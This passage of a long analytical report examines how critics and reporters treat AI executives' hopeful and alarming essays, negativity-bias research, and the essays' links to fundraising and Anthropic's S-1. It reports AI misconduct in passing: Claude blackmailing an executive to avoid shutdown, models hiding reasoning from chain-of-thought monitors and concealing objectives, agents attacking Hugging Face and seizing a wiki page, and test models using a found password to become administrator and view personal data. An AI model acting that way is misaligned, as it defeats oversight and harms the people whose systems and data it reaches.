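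The score deliberately leaves out hostility, because calling an essay "deranged", as 404 Media did with Zuckerberg's, doesn't test its claims. A fair comparison also needs hopeful and frightening predictions that are similarly bold. Human extinction is a much bolder prediction than better tutoring, so even unbiased people would question it more.

### Why promises might escape questions

A false promise does its audience little harm at first. Someone who reads that AI may prevent Alzheimer's disease doesn't need to act on it today, and no one campaigns against preventing the disease. But a warning that AI could help terrorists build a biological weapon is an argument for regulating AI companies, which gives those companies a reason to look for flaws in the evidence.

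Amodei requires more evidence for warnings that lead to laws. In "The Adolescence of Technology" he writes that government action can destroy economic value and coerce people who doubt the risks and may be right, so he wants limited rules until stronger evidence arrives. That is a sensible way to make laws, but it means that a warning needs more evidence than a promise before anyone acts on it.

His hopeful essay did ask governments to form a coalition of democracies with military superiority, and Tegmark and Belfield mostly attacked that request. People may check requests more strictly than descriptions, whether the text is hopeful or frightening.

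Harlan Stewart, whom Mowshowitz quotes, complains that the AI industry has reversed the burden of proof by making critics prove that a company's project will destroy the world, when the company should have to show that it will not. Amodei does say that people who consider disaster inevitable mistake "a vague conceptual argument" for "definitive proof", although his own prediction of a tenfold speed-up in biology rests on no rigorous method. But a claim that something is inevitable needs stronger support than a claim that it is possible, and Amodei accepts that disaster is possible. Stewart's complaint applies better to the industry's decisions about whether to keep building than to this passage.

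The press has sometimes dismissed frightening forecasts without examining them. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes a *Washington Post* article that called extinction by AI "a purely hypothetical risk" and cited critics who compared such claims to religion. Hopeful predictions, such as an end to most disease, are hypothetical too. Calling a risk hypothetical does little to check the forecast, because it doesn't address the reasons for expecting that risk.

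### Why warnings might escape them instead

Bad news attracts readers. The website Upworthy used to randomly show visitors different headlines for the same story and count the clicks. One headline about the end of California's ban on same-sex marriage said that millions were "very, very happy", while another said people would be embarrassed that the ban had ever existed.

In *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues analyzed 12,448 of these trials, with 53,699 headlines and about 205 million views. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes. An average headline got about 139 clicks per 10,000 views, so one negative word would add about three clicks and one positive word would remove one or two.

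That effect is small, though it could add up for an editor who chooses thousands of headlines. The most common negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful", so the trials mostly tested gloomy wording, not predictions of catastrophe. Clicks also don't show whether anyone checked a claim. A warning's popularity might lead an editor to have a reporter investigate it, or to print it as it stands.

Hopeful essays by rich executives also invite ridicule. The Verge read Amodei's first essay as a pitch to investors, and Ars Technica compared Altman's statements to a teenager's science fiction. An executive who warns about his own product is harder to mock, because he seems to be speaking against his interests.

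### What Amodei warned about

Amodei opens his second essay with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence". He thinks humanity is entering that stage. He promises to avoid "doomerism", in which he includes quasi-religious talk about AI risk as well as the belief that doom is inevitable. He also says he could be wrong about how fast AI will advance and about its dangers.

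He then turns to his imagined country of 50 million geniuses. Mowshowitz reprints his list of what to fear from it:

- The new country might have goals of its own and try to dominate the world.
- If it simply followed orders, terrorists could use its citizens to cause far more destruction.
- A dictator or a rogue company could use it to seize power.
- Even a peaceful country of this kind might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth.
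- The speed of change might destabilize societies in indirect ways.

Amodei takes a middle position on the first danger. He rejects the idea that AI only does what people ask, because models keep doing other things in tests. Axios mentions an experiment in which Claude blackmailed an executive over a supposed affair to avoid being shut down. He also rejects the idea that every powerful AI will seek power, because he thinks this assumes a machine obsessed with one narrow goal. He argues that some odd behavior will become persistent as AI gets better at long tasks, and that some of it will be destructive. He concludes that an intelligent, independent and poorly controlled system is dangerous even if nobody can say exactly how a disaster would happen.

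He doubts that many AI systems would keep one another in check, the idea on which Zuckerberg based his theory of safety seven months later. Companies train their systems in similar ways, so the systems might fail together, and many may be copies of a few underlying models. Where a technology favors attackers, a few hostile systems could also do harm that many friendly ones couldn't prevent.

Biological weapons worry him most among the possible misuses. He would bet against an attack as soon as AI makes one widely possible, but over several years he sees a serious risk of one that could kill millions. This is how small risks accumulate:

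chance of at least one attack in *n* years = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Amodei gives no figure for *p*, the chance in any one year, but if *p* were 3%, the chance over five years would be about 14%.

He first proposes better training, including the "constitution", a written set of principles that Anthropic uses to shape Claude's character. He supports export controls and limited regulation that could become stricter if evidence of danger grows. He also lists AI companies among the risks, admits that this is awkward for him to say, and asks for more scrutiny of how they are run.

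Amodei proposes progressive taxes, perhaps aimed at AI companies' profits, and tells billionaires that if they oppose a good version, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found these remedies more newsworthy than the warnings. Amodei would steer business customers towards doing more with the same staff instead of the same with fewer. He suggests that companies might eventually pay employees who no longer produce anything of economic value. He also writes that Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth.

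### How critics questioned the two essays

Axios questioned the warning least. It reported as fact that AI does 90% of the programming behind Anthropic's products. Kahn checked a similar figure, Amodei's early 2025 prediction that AI would write up to 90% of code within six to nine months. Kahn judged this largely true at Anthropic, but put the share at most other businesses at about 20% to 40%.

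Kahn also pointed out that Anthropic has a commercial interest in its safety work, because businesses like the reliability that comes with it. He called the essay partly a "novella-length marketing message", although he didn't doubt that Amodei was sincere. But he quoted no outside critic and made two of the essay's forecasts sound firmer than they were. Amodei wrote that AI will "disrupt" half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, but Kahn reported that it would eliminate them. Amodei also wrote that AI more capable than everyone "may" exist in one to two years, and Kahn wrote that it will.

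The most detailed objections came from people who thought Amodei wasn't worried enough. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with the essay's core message but put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 40%, and objected to Amodei's habit of linking such estimates with sensationalism. He argued that tests on today's models may reveal little about AI far more capable than people. He also corrected Amodei's claim that AI could barely produce a line of code three years earlier, pointing out that GPT-3.5, which could write some code, was already available.

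Mowshowitz called the essay good in many respects but accused Amodei of misrepresenting the people he disagreed with. He cited Yudkowsky's reply that the number of goals an AI has doesn't affect the danger, because power is as useful for a hundred goals as for one. He also repeated an objection he had made to the 2024 essay, that a country of geniuses would quickly build something smarter than itself. But he thought Amodei's date for powerful AI was too early, and put the chance of it arriving by the end of 2027 at less than 10%.

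| Type of check | "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) | "The Adolescence of Technology" (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed particular claims | Cowen, Mowshowitz, Greer, Barnett, Belfield, Tegmark | Mowshowitz, Greenblatt, Yudkowsky |
| Named or suspected a company or industry interest | The Verge, Quartz | Kahn, Stewart |
| Demanded evidence or a plan | Barnett, Tegmark | Greenblatt, Stewart |
| Went back to an earlier forecast | – | Kahn |

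These counts don't support the asymmetry claim. More people disputed the hopeful essay's claims, and equal numbers named an interest or demanded evidence for each essay. But the names come from the best-known responses, not a complete search, and Mowshowitz collected many reactions to the first essay in one place. Most of the toughest critics of both essays feared AI more than Amodei did. Few of the critics in the right-hand column suggested that he was exaggerating the dangers.

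Comparing how one outlet or reporter treated different texts removes some of these problems. Axios mentioned OpenAI's fundraising when it covered Altman's hopeful "The Intelligence Age", but didn't mention what Anthropic might gain from Amodei's warning. Kahn did the reverse, leaving out Altman's financial interest when he reviewed "The Gentle Singularity" in 2025 and naming Anthropic's interest in 2026.

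### Why the comparison is weak

When the first essay came out in October 2024, Amodei was much less prominent, and reporters had fewer of his forecasts to look back on. By the time the second came out in January 2026, his company had become a leading supplier of AI to businesses and had published its own examples of Claude misbehaving. A bigger company attracts more reporters, and they have more reason to ask about its motives.

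The second essay is also about 40% longer, so it gave critics more to dispute. Nobody has yet been able to check most of the first essay's forecasts, because the five to ten years of rapid progress Amodei predicts begin only once powerful AI exists. The warning about jobs has an end date, so reporters know when to check it.

The readers differed as well. Axios got the warning before publication. Readers of an essay about danger may already be worried about AI, while an essay about cures may attract investors and biologists. The two essays differed in all these ways as well as in tone, so comparing them can't show which differences mattered.

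### A second warning from inside a lab

Pachocki's "An Alien Mind", published in September 2026, makes a more technical case for alarm. He writes that AI is "grown more than designed". Companies repeat a simple training step an enormous number of times, which produces a system nobody fully understands. He therefore thinks people can't assume AI will share human principles.

Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, where an AI tries to achieve the goal people give it, from value alignment, where it acts decently when its instructions are unclear or the situation is new. When he stresses the long-term importance of alignment research, he means value alignment. He calls generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment as a whole. A more capable AI will keep meeting situations unlike those in its training, and it may not carry its values over to them.

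Companies use two main methods to train for alignment, and he finds a weakness in both. They can reward an AI for following written principles, but it may not apply them in unfamiliar cases. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face obeyed a limit on manipulating people but ignored other limits. Companies can also build on the parts of an AI's training text that show good behavior. But if they then train it hard on difficult goals, it may learn to distort good-sounding thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal.

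Since training can fail, OpenAI also reads its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write down while they work. The company rewards the results and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in it. Pachocki says this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and actions that trainers have to supervise. They have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing their reasoning down.

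He concludes that no lab can responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until auditors, governments or international bodies can enforce shared safety standards.

In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) discussed the essay alongside OpenAI's recent record. A few days earlier, the company had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. Evidence had also emerged that some of its agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that OpenAI had not disclosed this. These facts made Pachocki's fears more believable and also showed that his company had contributed to the danger.

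Kahn also found a circular argument. Pachocki's strongest reason for quickly training much smarter models is that they are needed to defend against dangerous AI, which makes more powerful AI the remedy for powerful AI. AI can be both the danger and the defense, because a defender may need better tools than an attacker. Pachocki warns against using defense as an excuse for recklessness and proposes combining research with slowdowns. But he never says how capable the defensive systems must be, so a lab could always claim that it needs to train another model.

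In *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, Mowshowitz welcomed Pachocki's essay and said Pachocki was "dropping truth bombs". He had been much more critical of Amodei's essay, which suggests he judges a warning partly by whether it goes far enough.

Pachocki also makes the reassuring claim that GPT-6 Astra is "significantly better aligned" than its predecessor. Kahn reported the bad news about monitoring but not this claim. A reporter would struggle to test either claim, since both rest largely on OpenAI's own experiments.

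### Do people believe bad news more easily?

Hilbig (2009), in *Sad, thus true*, ran three experiments on whether people are more likely to believe a fact when it is worded negatively. Some participants read that 20% of marriages end in divorce within ten years, while others read that 80% last ten years or longer. People were more likely to believe the negative version, although both give the same information. Lindgren, Lindholm and colleagues (2022), in *Trusting the Facts*, confirmed this bias in a later survey experiment.

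If people treated forecasts about AI the same way, they would accept warnings more readily than promises, which is the opposite of the asymmetry claim. But the bias may depend on distance. In *Negative Is True Here and Now*, Jaffé and Greifeneder (2020) asked 134 people in Germany to judge 56 statistics, half worded positively and half negatively. One group read that the statistics were about Germany, and the other read that they were about Ireland.

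| Country in the statement | Negative versions judged true | Positive versions judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 65% | 62% |
| Ireland | 58% | 62% |

The German difference was small enough to be due to chance. The Irish difference was statistically significant in the main analysis but not in a stricter one that allowed for variation between statements. Jaffé and Greifeneder expected this pattern because they think people give more weight to advantages when something is far away. This might also help a hopeful essay about abundance in the 2030s, which is distant in time, but they varied the country and not the date.

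In five further studies, *Negative or Negated, Thus True?* found that words such as "not" caused the effect more consistently than bad content did. A leader might therefore make a hopeful promise more believable just by wording it as a negation, as in "No child will die of malaria."

Experiments on messages about AI have had more mixed results. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions that described AI as a threat to humanity, a source of present harms such as bias, or a benefit, depending on their group. A control group saw no headlines.

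The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Yet the 4,800 participants in the last experiment rated catastrophe as less likely than either present harms or benefits. This is the best experimental support for the asymmetry claim, since people seem to doubt the most frightening forecasts more than the hopeful ones. Careful people would also respond this way if they thought a forecast of extinction needed stronger evidence than a forecast of, say, better medical care.

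Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans a hopeful text about AI and the environment, a worrying one, or no text. People then rated AI's environmental effect from −100 to 100. The hopeful text raised the average rating by about 21 points, and the worrying text lowered it by about 29. The worrying text also made people about 11 points more pessimistic about what AI would do to humanity, while the hopeful text had no clear effect on that question.

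The worrying text therefore affected a wider range of people's opinions. But the hopeful text was mainly about saving energy in buildings, while the worrying one was about AI in general, which could explain the difference. The hopeful text increased people's interest in AI-controlled thermostats and in paying for a chatbot, and the worrying text did not clearly reduce either. Whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference.

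*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) describes an experiment in which 862 people in Germany read an article about a chatbot that answered patients' questions better than doctors did. Readers trusted AI more after a version that stressed progress than after one that stressed risk. In a second experiment, 868 people read about AI and jobs before talking to a chatbot. The hopeful version increased trust only indirectly, by making readers less afraid.

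All three teams measured what people believed, felt or wanted afterwards. None recorded whether participants looked for evidence, and none tested whether a company leader's name made a difference. The participants were members of the public, but reporters and specialists do most of the checking.

### A study that would settle the question

A better study would compare individual claims instead of whole essays, because most essays contain both hopeful and frightening claims. Researchers could pair Amodei's forecast of a 95% fall in cancer deaths with his warning of a biological attack that kills millions, then compare how reporters checked each. The two claims in each pair should be as close as possible in date and size of effect. The researchers should also record whether the author asks for a law, since that might lead reporters to ask more questions.

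Coders would then give every article about a claim one point for each of the four parts of scrutiny it contains. They would also note whether a critic thought the author had gone too far or not far enough. Some texts won't fit neatly under hope or fear, so coders would need a mixed category. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes an earlier scheme with a similar category. It sorts AI news into four narratives: existential risk, enthusiasm for faster development, immediate harms, and a balanced view of the risks.

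Two people who don't know the hypothesis should code each article separately. Simple agreement between them can mislead when a check is rare. Suppose each coder finds that 20% of articles name the author's interest, and the two agree on 90% of articles. By chance alone they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69

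That is usually good enough, but much less impressive than 90%.

The larger problem is that too few essays exist. Suppose 30% of articles about hopeful essays quote an independent critic, against 45% of articles about frightening ones. With about 160 unrelated articles of each kind, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. But articles about the same essay resemble one another, so the researchers would need more of them:

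articles needed = 160 × (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *m* is the number of articles per essay and *r* measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With 20 articles per essay and an *r* of 0.1, the total rises to 464 articles on each kind of essay. That would take about 24 hopeful and 24 frightening essays, but the genre has only twelve core texts. Comparing hopeful and frightening claims within the same essay would help, because the author, date and company stay the same. Speeches and interviews could also supply more material.

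An experiment with working reporters could directly test whether they check hopeful forecasts less strictly than frightening ones. Half would receive a leader's forecast that AI will save a million lives a year by 2035, and half a forecast that it will cause a million deaths a year by then, with equally strong evidence attached. The researchers would record which reporters opened the evidence, called an outside expert or asked what the company stood to gain. Adding a request for a new law to half of the forecasts of each kind could show whether reporters were reacting to the fear or to the request.

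## Reading the essays as marketing, fundraising and recruitment

Anyone checking a leader's essay should ask what the author's company stands to gain from it. Some critics go further and argue that leaders write the essays only for that gain. They may mean that the essays sell products, raise money or attract staff. An essay could do one of these without the others, so each claim needs its own evidence.

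To show that an essay works as marketing, a researcher would need to find customers who chose one lab over another partly because of it. For fundraising, the evidence would be investors who cite the essay, or documents in which the company uses the essay's vision to sell shares. For recruitment, it would be new employees who mention the essay without prompting, or a jump in applications that didn't occur at a rival without an essay.

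None of this would prove intent, because an essay can raise money even if its author wrote it for another reason. Drafts and internal emails would be better evidence, but outsiders rarely see them unless a lawsuit makes them public.

### The critics' case

In December 2024 the technology journalist Brian Merchant published *AI Generated Business*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. He argued that the promise of AGI helped OpenAI raise enormous sums before it had a dependable way to make money. If so, investors' belief that AGI is coming matters more to the company than exactly when it arrives.

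That argument fits 2024 better than 2026. Anthropic's revenue rose to $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic can now show investors more than a promise, but it also has larger bills. Rijo reports that it has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases over roughly two decades, nearly all for computing.

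Kate Aronoff, a climate reporter, attacked Amodei's June 2026 policy essay in The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God*. She argued that he poses as someone with special knowledge of how to regulate his company but, like every chief executive, wants "to write his own rules". She noted that his essay came soon after news that Anthropic was nearing a valuation of $1 trillion.

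Aronoff is right that companies like to write their own rules. But one of the rules Amodei proposed would let the government block the release of models it considers too risky, including Anthropic's. To show that Amodei was serving himself, a critic would have to show that his rules would hurt competitors more than Anthropic, for example because a smaller company couldn't afford the audits. Aronoff also calls the benefits Amodei promises "ill-defined", which is unfair because "Machines of Loving Grace" attaches percentages to them.

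In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for the work of critics who accept a company's claims about its own power and then attack the frightening result. A critic who warns that Claude could end civilization, for example, also advertises it to potential customers as extraordinarily capable. But such warnings can also be bad for business. When a safety lead at Anthropic spoke publicly about the risk of extinction before the company's share sale, The State of AI, a site that follows the industry, called it an awkward thing to take to investors.

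Vinsel's point is useful, but it applies only when a claim about the technology's power is exaggerated. Amodei's 2024 description of AI that could prove unsolved theorems might have seemed like hype, but in November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. A reader has to check whether the technology can do what the critic fears before calling the criticism hype.

Barkett considers the view that these essays are signals to investors and regulators. On this view, talk of inevitability supports a company's valuation and talk of helping humanity makes regulation less likely. He calls it "not wrong" but incomplete, because he thinks the essays also create the role of trusted guardian from which the leaders then speak. The difference affects the remedy, because disclosure rules might be enough to deal with a sales pitch but wouldn't remove an authority that the public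 had already accepted.

### Essay dates and money dates

People who read the essays as fundraising most often cite their timing as evidence. Axios pointed out in 2024 that "The Intelligence Age" appeared just before OpenAI raised money, and The Verge and Quartz said something similar about Amodei's first essay. The table compares the dates of the twelve core texts, and Suleyman's essay for Microsoft, with the date of each company's closest new funding round, quarterly results or share filing.

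| Essay | Date | Closest money event | Essay came |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Intelligence Age" (OpenAI) | 23 September 2024 | $6.6 billion funding round, 2 October 2024 | 9 days before |
| "Machines of Loving Grace" (Anthropic) | 11 October 2024 | Further $4 billion from Amazon, 22 November 2024 | 42 days before |
| "Reflections" (OpenAI) | early January 2025 | $40 billion funding round, 31 March 2025 | about 12 weeks before |
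| "Three Observations" (OpenAI) | 9 February 2025 | The same round | 50 days before |
| "The Gentle Singularity" (OpenAI) | 10 June 2025 | The same round | 71 days after |
| "Personal Superintelligence" (Meta) | 30 July 2025 | Quarterly results, 30 July 2025 | the same day |
| "Towards Humanist Superintelligence" (Microsoft) | 6 November 2025 | Quarterly results, 29 October 2025 | 8 days after |
| "The Adolescence of Technology" (Anthropic) | 26 January 2026 | $30 billion funding round, 12 February 2026 | 17 days before |
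| "Policy on the AI Exponential" (Anthropic) | 10 June 2026 | Confidential draft S-1, 1 June 2026 | 9 days after |
| "The Future is for Everyone" (Meta) | 10 August 2026 | Quarterly results, late July 2026 | about 2 weeks after |
| "An Alien Mind" (OpenAI) | 6 September 2026 | Share sale in preparation, no fixed date | – |
| "We Must Pace the Frontier" (Anthropic) | 12 September 2026 | Public S-1, 26 October 2026 | 44 days before |
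| "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (Anthropic) | 30 November 2026 | Share sale closed, 20 November 2026 | 10 days after |

Seven of the twelve essays with a dated event fall within 30 days of it. That sounds suspicious until one works out how many would do so by chance. Suppose a company has four money events a year, spread evenly, and an essay counts as close if it comes out up to 30 days before or after one:

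days close to an event = 4 × 60 = 240

share of the year = 240 / 365 ≈ 66%

Seven of the leaders' twelve dates fell near an event, compared with about eight expected if they had picked dates at random.

Assuming four events a year is a simplification, since OpenAI announced few funding rounds in the period of Altman's essays. A closer calculation is possible for Anthropic, which had a busy 2026. In late May, it announced a $65 billion round, and on 1 June it confidentially sent regulators a draft of its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public (Anthropic, 2026). These events, February's round, and the autumn's filings and share sale put 197 of the 339 days up to 5 December (58%) within 30 days of a money event. Three of Amodei's four essays that year were published that close to an event. If the four essays had been timed at random, at least three would have been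 that close about 44% of the time.

A determined critic can also raise the count by including more kinds of event. "The Gentle Singularity" has no funding round within two months, but the day before it appeared, OpenAI told reporters that its annualized revenue had reached $10 billion. "Reflections" came about two weeks before the announcement of Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centers, and "Three Observations" came 19 days after that announcement. Including those two events would put ten of the twelve essays close to a financial announcement. Anyone who wants to use timing as evidence should decide which events count before looking at the dates.

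The law can also lead company leaders to avoid publishing essays close to fundraising. American rules restrict publicity that might increase demand for shares before a company files to sell them. One rule protects most statements made more than 30 days before the filing, as long as they don't mention the sale. "We Must Pace the Frontier" appeared 44 days before Anthropic's filing. That may be a coincidence, but how close an essay appears to a filing doesn't prove whether its author had commercial motives.

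Only Meta's date looks planned. Zuckerberg's "Personal Superintelligence" came out on the day Meta reported results, when investors were already listening to the company. There are only four results days a year, so an essay published on a random day would fall on one about 1% of the time. With twelve essays, the chance of at least one falling on a results day is about 12%. Zuckerberg's essay was also short and appeared on Meta's own website.

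### The same vision in a prospectus

Anthropic's pitch to investors is better evidence. In a video for investors, Amodei said the company could help create "an age of miracles" in which humanity solves problems that have eluded it for millennia, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). He also said Anthropic had to manage the risks carefully and run a viable business.

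The wording of Anthropic's S-1 is close to that of Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace". Turner (2026), in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, quotes a passage from the filing in which Anthropic says it believes AI will "profoundly accelerate" progress in biology and medicine, potentially curing cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and the major infectious diseases. The essay has a similar list. Anthropic therefore used the essay's vision to sell shares, but it doesn't follow that Amodei wrote the essay for that purpose two years earlier.

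Anthropic's pricing announcement (2026) set the price at $83 a share, above the planned range of $70 to $78. Anthropic (2026) later reported that 1.127 billion shares were sold, including about 24 million that belonged to existing shareholders. The rest raised roughly $91.6 billion for the company before fees. Each extra dollar on the share price was worth about $1.1 billion to Anthropic, so even a small increase in investors' enthusiasm would have been worth a lot of money.

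Anthropic had to be more careful in its prospectus than Amodei did in the essay he posted on his website in 2024, which wasn't subject to the rules for selling shares to the public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement, which includes the prospectus, says something false about an important matter or misleads by leaving out a fact. The company usually can't defend itself by showing that the mistake was honest. Congress has given companies some protection when their forecasts turn out wrong, but not in an initial public offering.

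| Subject | Amodei in public | Anthropic in its S-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | Cancer cases and deaths cut by 95% or more within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI | AI "potentially curing" cancer and other diseases, with no date or percentage in the passage |
| Jobs | AI disrupts half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years | Disruption like that of earlier technologies, "but greater in magnitude" |
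| Extreme danger | Within 6 to 12 months, AI could lead a swarm of agents that takes over the internet (September 2026) | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| AI that improves AI | Will probably have a smaller effect than people imagine (2024) | The core of the business plan, in Mowshowitz's reading |
| Slowing down | Labs should slow their capability gains (September 2026) | Only together with the rest of the industry, in Mowshowitz's reading |

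Anthropic's S-1 keeps the general direction of Amodei's forecasts but omits most of the numbers and dates. If his hopes for medicine were only advertising, the company's lawyers had a good reason to cut them, yet they left them in. This is only weak evidence that the hopes are sound, because the passage is qualified with "we believe" and "potentially". Courts treat an honest opinion differently from a false statement of fact, so that wording makes the passage hard to sue over.

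The entry on AI that improves AI shows the opposite. In 2024 Amodei played this down in a footnote. Two years later, the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals without such AI, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Rijo reports that in an amendment a week later, Anthropic added that it might "imminently" reach its safety policy's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Investors received a more dramatic account of the near future than readers of the 2024 essay did, though two years of progress may explain the change.

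### Ninety pages of risk

Anthropic devotes more than 90 pages of the S-1 to risk factors, the things that could go wrong for investors. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public, and calls the risk factors the wildest ever in such a filing. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, found that SpaceX's risk factors took up 38 pages.

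Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" in the same document. He said it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treated alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. He thought the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible.

Mills and Mowshowitz disagree because Mills compares Anthropic with other companies selling shares, next to which it sounds apocalyptic, while Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, mentions that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. A sentence about what AI "could" pose is mild compared with that estimate.

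Passages that other reporters quote from the S-1 only partly support Mowshowitz. According to Nolan, Anthropic says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this may reduce its ability to measure their alignment. It also warns that misaligned models could undermine the safety research it increasingly leaves to them. These warnings do not read like a description of an ordinary engineering problem. The passages give more support to Mowshowitz's point about tone. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, quotes a warning that flaws in one Claude model could pass into the next and compound there. Anthropic then describes the danger in commercial terms, saying that its ability to release useful models "could be adversely affected".

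Risk factors have to end this way because they exist to warn shareholders about risks to their money. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the public gets very little from those pages, and wants AI companies to produce a second prospectus about the risks to everyone else. Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology" is perhaps the closest to one so far, but he had no legal duty to make it complete.

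The warnings are also not especially strong evidence of what Anthropic believes. A company may be sued for leaving out a risk, but rarely for listing one that never materializes, so lawyers add every risk they can think of. Readers can therefore infer little from the length of the warnings about how worried anyone is.

Anthropic's disclosures are more informative than the warnings because they give outsiders something to check, which the essays seldom do. Mills reports that four of the company's models gained access to real outside systems during security tests, and that one of them used a password it had found to become an administrator, then looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no sign that the models were pursuing goals of their own. Nolan reports that the company also told investors the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

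Anthropic also treats its leader's public image as a business matter. Nolan lists Amodei's reputation among the five risks that stood out. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports a warning that the company's position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny" and harsher regulation. If damage to Amodei's reputation would hurt sales, a good reputation presumably helps them, which gives the marketing reading some support from the company itself. However, many companies with a famous founder include a similar warning.

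Barkett's argument about authority also applies to the legal structure described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company says on the cover that its unusual structure is consistent with its commitment to AI safety. Anthropic's founders control a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters but no right to profits. A trust with no financial stake elects most of the directors. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Investors accepted this structure and paid more than the planned price. Being seen as responsible guardians of AI may therefore bring the founders more than money, because it helps justify their control.

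### Sales and the essays

There is little evidence for reading the essays as marketing. Kahn called "The Adolescence of Technology" partly a marketing message because businesses value reliability. That argument is plausible. According to Rijo, more than 11,900 customers were each spending at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic at the end of September 2026, and an essay about safety might reassure a cautious lawyer or director who has to approve a purchase that large.

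Companies that spend heavily on AI models usually test them. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, and by about 47% from the second to the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth mainly to the models, writing that customers disliked several of Anthropic's releases and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" during that slower quarter, but the timing alone doesn't show that the essay reduced growth, or that his January essay caused the spring boom.

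The essays may have worked better as advertising for the whole industry than for any one company. A reader who comes to believe that AI will transform medicine has a reason to buy AI products, but not necessarily Anthropic's. An essay would then be a poor investment for the company that paid for it, unless readers also remember who wrote it.

### Who joins, and who leaves

Critch thought the people building AI were the most important audience for "Machines of Loving Grace", but it is hard to find one who says an essay persuaded them to take a job.

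Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner and critic of Anthropic, makes the best-known version of the recruitment argument. He claims that Anthropic publicly says things that attract effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities that have long worried about AI. He says that dozens of Anthropic employees who work on making AI more capable wouldn't do that work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If he is right, the company's reputation for caution brings it talented staff whom its rivals can't hire. But Samin gives his own impression, not the employees' accounts, and he wants them to stop doing that work. His argument also covers everything the company says, and Amodei's essays are only a small part of that.

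Anthropic was attracting researchers concerned about safety before Amodei published any of these essays. He left OpenAI in December 2020, and fourteen other researchers eventually followed, according to Contrary Research. One founder told it that the group believed models would keep improving with more computing power and that making them safe would take more than size, and that "we really trusted each other". In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, resigned, complaining that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month, five months before "Machines of Loving Grace" appeared.

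Besides writing his own essays, Amodei used to give every new employee a copy of *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, a history of the Manhattan Project, according to *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026).

An essay that states high principles can also cause trouble with staff, who are well placed to compare it with what the company does. Two weeks after "The Adolescence of Technology" appeared, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, resigned. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. This is close to a complaint that conduct didn't match words, but it was about values in general, not a promise in a particular essay.

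Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported that another Anthropic researcher had quit that September, objecting to the leading labs' whole enterprise and warning that they were "gambling with our lives". It also reported that a colleague put the odds of extinction from AI above 10%. The article came out two days before Amodei called for a slowdown, so perhaps he wrote partly to reassure his own employees. This idea is as plausible as the fundraising theory, and so far it rests on the same kind of evidence, the closeness of two dates.

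### What the authors can say in reply

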